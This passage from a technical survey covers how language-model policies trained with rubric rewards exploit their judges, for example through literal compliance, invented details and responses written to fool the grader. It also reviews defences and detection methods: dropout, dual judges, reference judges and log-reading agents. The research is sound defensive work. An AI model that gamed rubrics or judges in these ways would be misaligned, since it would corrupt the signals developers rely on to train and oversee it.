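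Yang and colleagues first tested how often a rubric gives the better of two responses the higher score. Across nine sets of response pairs, this accuracy averaged 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly, 74.0% for the best existing method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. The number of criteria hardly grew (from 4.36 to 4.66 per rubric on one benchmark), so most of the gain came from better criteria. When the attacker described possible defects instead of writing a bad answer, accuracy was 71.7%.

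The RubricArmor study used GRPO to train three small policies on rubrics for 2,000 real user requests, then tested them on health questions with doctors' criteria that were not used in training. A 7-billion-parameter policy scored 28.9 before training, 29.6 after training on directly written rubrics and 32.2 after training on RubricArmor's. This is only indirect evidence of less exploitation, because the policy may simply have learned more from the better rubrics.

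By default, one language model acts as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer, so a defect it can't recognise may survive every round. With personal rubrics, the quality judge would also have to rely on a general idea of a good review rather than the user's. One safeguard would be to check each repaired criterion against the user's own texts, as PARL does with new criteria, and reject any criterion those texts don't meet.

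### Leaving countable criteria to code

A program can check some criteria without relying on a judge's opinion. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called RLR³ to train a model that answers questions about images. For each checkable criterion, a language model copies a value from the response, such as a time or a number, and a program compares it with the correct value. A judge gives no credit, half credit or full credit on each of the other criteria.

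The extracting model never receives the correct value, because it might output that value instead of the one in the response. Neither it nor the judge receives the image, because either might infer the answer from the image and credit a response that didn't contain it.

To test these precautions, Yu and colleagues wrote 1,000 bad responses and measured how often each version of the system gave them undeserved credit:

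| Version | Accuracy on ordinary responses | Undeserved credit: no final answer | Undeserved credit: wrong but plausible | Undeserved credit: written to fool the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0% | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Correct values visible | 94.6% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No checking program | 95.3% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

The version without the program looks slightly better than the full method on ordinary responses, and its weakness shows only on the bad ones. This is a good reason to test any judge on deliberately bad drafts before training with it.

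The program doesn't prevent all errors, because a language model still has to read the response first. When responses were written to fool the system, the full method gave undeserved credit on 21.4% of the criteria that the program checked.

Policies trained with RLR³ scored an average of 0.8 to 1.7 points higher across 15 image benchmarks than policies rewarded only for correct final answers. The two kinds of training differed in both the criteria and the checking, so the comparison doesn't show how much the checking contributed.

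For the kitchen reviewer, code alone can check the exclamation marks and the opening sentence, while checking the comparison with an older product could take both a model and code. The model would extract the older toaster's name from the draft, and a program would look for it in a list of products the reviewer has owned, which is withheld from the model. This would catch an invented toaster but not an empty comparison with a real one. Code also doesn't prevent literal compliance, since a policy that opens every toaster review with "Toast." satisfies the rule about short openings each time.

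### Hiding part of the rubric at each step

Rubric Dropout makes the reward less predictable during training. Its inventors, Yang and colleagues at Scale AI (a different group from RubricArmor's), leave a random share of the criteria out of the reward at each step. If $m_k$ is 1 when criterion $k$ counts and 0 when it doesn't, $w_k$ is its weight and $s_k$ is the judge's verdict, the reward is

$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

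Another method varies which of the rubric's criteria are scored from step to step, always keeping at least three. All drafts in a GRPO group are scored on the same criteria, since comparing them would otherwise be meaningless. A trick that satisfies one criterion earns no reward from that criterion on steps that leave it out. The method needs no extra calls to the judge.

The table shows Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores late in training (steps 400–600), when GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward. The test rubrics shared no criteria with the training rubrics.

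| Policy size | Medicine: full rubric | Medicine: about half hidden | Science: full rubric | Science: about half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 37.8 |

Dropout mainly slows the decline that follows the peak. In science, the largest policy still lost 16.4 points after its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 without it. In medicine, the same policy peaked at 31.2 with the full rubric and 31.5 with half of it hidden, so a developer who could recognise the peak and stop there would gain little from dropout.

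Differences between training runs may explain some of the smaller gains, but they are less likely to explain the seven-point gain in science. Yang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter medical policy twice with half the rubric hidden. One run scored 26.2, which is the figure in the table. The other scored 23.1, no better than training with the full rubric. Nearly all their other results come from single runs.

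In medicine, hiding 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than using the full rubric. A method that gives extra weight to criteria on which the drafts in a group differ also did worse, scoring 27.0 against 28.2 for the full rubric. Yang and colleagues suggest that the extra weight falls on the criteria the policy is learning to exploit. If so, a method that helps GRPO tell drafts apart may also speed up exploitation. But they tested a simplified version of the method, and only once.

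#### Why dropout doesn't remove the incentive

Let $\delta_k$ be a draft's verdict on criterion $k$ minus the group's average verdict. If each criterion is hidden with probability $f$, a draft's expected lead over its group, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, only shrinks by a factor of $1-f$. The random selection adds variance of

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

Under dropout, a three-point lead from a single criterion has three times the variance of the same lead spread evenly over three criteria. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proven explanation, for why dropout might slow narrow tricks more than broad improvement.

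The same calculation shows that dropout is limited because, on average, it still favours the drafts that the full rubric favours. If a joke about the manual earns points under the full rubric, it also earns them whenever its criterion is included, so training still rewards the policy for joking in every review.

Personal rubrics also have fewer criteria to hide than the medical training rubrics, which averaged about 30. If a personal rubric has five criteria and at least three must remain, the system can hide at most two. The remaining three allow only four different scores if they have equal weights, so more drafts would tie.

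Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout further. If a rubric contains both "uses a casual tone" and "sounds conversational", hiding each independently with probability 0.5 hides both only a quarter of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and hides them together. Yang and colleagues report that Block Dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout. The 2.8 comes from the medical policy, which had two runs with each method, and averaging both runs reduces the difference to 0.85.

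### Combining two judges

*Judging the Judges* first measured how much the choice of judge matters. Training the same 4-billion-parameter policy on the same rubrics with five different judges gave HealthBench scores between 0.296 and 0.339, compared with 0.257 before training. GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge in earlier studies, produced the highest-scoring policy, but it also graded this test, which gave that policy an advantage.

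The paper's method, RaRE, uses two judges that each read the rubric and then give an overall rating from 1 to 5. RaRE computes each judge's expected rating and weights it by $1/(1+\text{variance})$, so a less certain rating counts for less. A judge that assigns 60% probability to a 3 and 40% to a 4 has a variance of 0.24 and a weight of 0.81, while a judge that assigns all its probability to one rating has a weight of 1.

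If the two ratings differ by more than a threshold, RaRE replaces the response's reward with the average of the other responses in its group. This makes the response's advantage zero, so the policy learns nothing from that response. In medicine, the threshold was 30% of the scale, or 1.2 points.

Take the earlier case in which the four toaster drafts deserved 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, but a lenient judge raised D to 0.8. Suppose a second judge scores D correctly at 0.4 and agrees with the first on the others. The two differ by 0.4 on D, so D gets the average of the other three:

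| Case | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantages with correct verdicts | +1.41 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Lenient judge alone | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Two judges, D skipped | +1.63 | −0.82 | −0.82 | 0 |

Training no longer reinforces D, but it doesn't discourage D either, and it still pushes the policy away from B and C.

With DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini as judges, the weighted average alone scored 0.330, lower than training with either judge by itself. Skipping disagreements raised it to 0.364. Since GPT-4o-mini was again both judge and grader, the researchers had GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from a different company, regrade the same responses:

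| Training judge | Graded by GPT-4o-mini | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| RaRE (DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini) | 36.35 | 35.45 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.81 | 33.15 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.89 | 30.80 |
| GPT-4o | 33.54 | 28.47 |

RaRE stayed ahead, so the shared judge doesn't explain its lead. Its judging also cost about a quarter as much as using GPT-4o alone.

The graders' disagreements are consistent with one of them giving undeserved credit. In four further runs with GPT-4o-mini and a newer DeepSeek model, RaRE skipped about 25% of responses, and GPT-4o-mini had rated 99.6% of these higher than DeepSeek had. In one case, the rubric required a response to say that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow. The response argued that overriding it could be justified, but GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99, while DeepSeek rated it 1.96.

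RaRE's results are sensitive to the threshold, though. On half of the HealthBench questions, it scored 0.365 with a threshold of 0.30 but only 0.235 with 0.25, compared with 0.331 when it skipped no responses. With another pair of judges, skipping just 2% of responses lowered the score from 0.314 to 0.273. Such a large effect from so few responses suggests that training runs vary a good deal. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, RaRE averaged 0.412 over five runs and the best single judge averaged 0.406, a difference that was not statistically significant.

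Using two judges doesn't help when both make the same mistake. If both accept "has its quirks" as a concrete flaw, the draft still gets the reward. Judges will probably also disagree more about style than about medicine, so the system might skip the drafts that contain the kitchen reviewer's most unusual habits.

*Judging the Judges* also tried a simpler measure, a penalty on length. It cut a policy's average response from about 3,900 characters to 1,800, while the score rose from 0.296 to 0.314. The test cut off responses at 1,024 tokens, which already put long ones at a disadvantage. For personal rubrics, it might be better to penalise drafts for differing from the user's usual length, since some users write long reviews.

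### Monitoring training for exploitation

#### A reference judge from another model family

The most direct check is to have a reference judge regularly score the same test drafts as the training judge. The reference judge should come from another model family. The policies trained with GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek were tied when GPT-4o-mini graded them, but the GPT-4o-mini policy was more than two points behind when GLM-5.3-Flash regraded them.

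A reference judge may give lower scores than the training judge because it is stricter, so the sign of exploitation is a widening gap between their scores, especially if the reference judge's score is falling. Cost limits how often developers can check. The reference judge that Yang and colleagues used cost about 20 times as much per token as their training judge.

If developers use the reference judge to choose the final checkpoint, they favour checkpoints that happen to suit its errors, so they should use a different judge for the final test. A reference judge's scores also won't reveal that the rubric rewards the wrong thing, because it scores text against the same rubric used in training.

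#### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning signal that needs no judge. It measures how differently the policy would write if it could see the rubric, in three steps:

1. The current policy, with the rubric in its prompt, writes $K=10$ answers to each of $N=300$ test prompts.
2. The same policy computes how probable each answer is, first with the rubric in the prompt and then without it.
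3. The self-internalization gap is the average difference:

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\big[\ell(o_{ij}\mid x_i)-\ell(o_{ij}\mid x_i,R_i)\big]$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is an answer to prompt $x_i$ with rubric $R_i$, and $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. The gap is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric the way it would with it.

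In each of four training runs, two in medicine and two in science, the gap closely followed the score from Mahmoud and colleagues' panel of three frontier models, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Two curves that both climb early in training will correlate strongly, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. The gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score in every run, though that is a wide margin for a medical run of about 450 steps. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end, so it didn't help in deciding when to stop.

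The gap measures how far the policy has learned to satisfy the rubric, not whether the rubric is right. If the kitchen rubric rewards a joke in every review, a policy that always includes one will appear to have learned well.

The comparison does not work for a personalised system whose normal prompt already contains the user's rubric, because the two prompts are then the same and the gap is always zero. A system that normally gives the policy only the user's history could compare that prompt with one that adds the rubric.

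#### An agent that reads the logs

Wang and colleagues built the Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA), a language-model agent that searches training logs for signs of exploitation. Each log entry contains the training step, the prompt, the response and its score. The agent can inspect entries and run calculations, and it must report when exploitation began, with evidence.

CHERRL, a training environment with planted judging errors, provides a reference step for the start of exploitation to compare with the agent's answer. Researchers compute this step from the score without the planted bonus, a score that isn't in the log. The reference step is only approximate. For the planted format on instruction-following tasks, different thresholds put it anywhere between steps 301 and 443, so an agent that reported step 400 might be late or exactly right.

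Planted features are also easier to recognise than many real errors. Repeated self-praise stands out in a log, whereas "has its quirks" looks like ordinary writing until an agent notices it in hundreds of reviews. For a personalised policy, developers should add each user's own texts to the log so that the agent can tell a phrase the policy has learned to exploit from one the user has always written.

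### Testing on texts and criteria kept out of training

The developers can set aside some of the kitchen reviewer's forty reviews as a test. They might infer the rubric from the first thirty and keep the last ten away from the rubric generator and out of the policy's training data and prompt. The reviewer must have written those ten without the policy's help.

The first use of these reviews is to check the rubric. If they often fail a criterion, the criterion is wrong or out of date, or describes an occasional habit. The second is to detect exaggeration. If the reviewer jokes about the manual in three of the ten reviews and the policy does so in nine of ten drafts, the policy is exaggerating the habit. Drafts should score about the same on the rubric as the real reviews, so if the reviews average 0.80 and the drafts average 0.98, the policy may be exploiting the rubric.

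Developers can also test on criteria left out of the reward, as the RubricArmor and Rubric Dropout experiments did. For example, a different rubric generator could infer a second rubric from a person's ten reserved reviews. Suppose training raises the policy's score on the first rubric from 0.60 to 0.95, while its score on the second falls from 0.60 to 0.45. The policy has then improved on the first rubric at the expense of the person's other writing habits.

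A score that stays level on the second rubric is harder to interpret. In medicine, a better answer usually improves on many criteria at once, but a text generator can learn to open a review with a short sentence without getting better at the comparisons in it. Two rubric generators may also make the same mistake, such as inferring from three late parcels that the user is interested in delivery.

### Judging without the rubric

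In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment, the judges' preference reversed when the rubric was removed, so every test should include some comparisons without a rubric. For personalised writing, the judge could read several of the user's past texts and choose which of two new drafts suits the user better. This can expose a draft that meets every criterion but reads like a checklist.

Such judges are unreliable on style, however. In the closest test by Jangra and colleagues, the best judge was right about 68% of the time. Suppose the trained policy's draft really suits the reviewer better in 70% of pairs. If the judge's errors are random, it will prefer that draft in only about 57% of them:

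$$0.68\times0.70+0.32\times0.30\approx0.57$$

Distinguishing 57% from chance takes nearly 200 comparisons. A judge without a rubric may also rely on general taste and prefer tidy prose for a reviewer who doesn't write that way, a bias that more comparisons won't correct.

### Swapping rubrics between users

A high score on the kitchen reviewer's rubric may mean that the policy writes well for this reviewer, or that it has learned tricks that work on everyone's rubric. A swapped-user test would help to distinguish the two. The version described here is a proposal, but parts of it have precedents. Sawant scored bloggers' real posts on trait lists written for other bloggers, and LaMP-QA gave models a random user's profile.

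The policy writes reviews of the same products for two users, $u$ and $v$, and the judge scores both sets on both rubrics. Let $S_{uv}$ be the average score of drafts written for $u$ on the rubric of $v$. The advantage of matching drafts to their own user is

$$D=\frac{S_{uu}+S_{vv}-S_{uv}-S_{vu}}{2}$$

Using all four scores cancels two distractions. A lenient rubric raises the scores of both users' drafts, and drafts that are good in general score higher on both rubrics. In this invented example, the second user is a gardener:

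| Policy | Kitchen drafts, kitchen rubric | Kitchen drafts, gardener's rubric | Gardener's drafts, kitchen rubric | Gardener's drafts, gardener's rubric | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| After training | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.03 |

Training raised both users' scores on their own rubrics by at least 0.25, but the drafts became less personal. The policy has either learned tricks that satisfy both rubrics or started writing in a way that suits everyone.

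The drafts' $D$ should be compared with the $D$ of the users' real texts. Both users need to have reviewed similar products, or the difference may reflect what they wrote about. If $D$ is close to zero even for the real texts, the rubrics don't distinguish the users and can't be used to test whether the policy does. If $D$ is much higher for the drafts than for the real texts, the policy is probably exaggerating each person's habits. The test is harder and more useful when the two users have similar tastes.

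The rubrics for the final test should come from reserved texts. If the policy had the scoring rubrics in its prompt, a high $D$ might show only that it can follow instructions. The test also doesn't distinguish a user's preference from an accidental feature of their writing. A criterion about late parcels might perfectly separate the kitchen reviewer from the gardener even if neither wants late parcels mentioned in a review.

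### Asking the users

Only users can say whether they want to keep a distinctive habit, so a study could recruit a few dozen of them. The following design for such a study is also a proposal.

Each user would see pairs of drafts in random order, one from the policy trained on the rubric and one from a model that was only fine-tuned on users' texts, which is harder to beat than a model that writes generic drafts. The user would choose the draft they would rather post, then edit it to their satisfaction. The edits would show which criteria in the rubric were wrong. If a user deleted the opening sentence every time, for example, that would be clearer evidence than a rating of 3 out of 5.

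Users can't detect repetition across drafts by comparing a single pair. A joke about the manual may win the first comparison but become irritating by the fifth review, so users should also compare sets of five or ten drafts. They should judge texts written in their name separately from texts written for them to read.

The user should be the unit of analysis, because twenty people who each judge ten pairs don't provide 200 independent opinions. An average can also hide that a policy pleases most people but fails those with unusual tastes, so results for the worst-served users should appear beside the average.

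Users also misjudge drafts. A user who reviews kitchen appliances will notice an invented toaster, but may miss a wrong wattage or like a draft because it flatters them.
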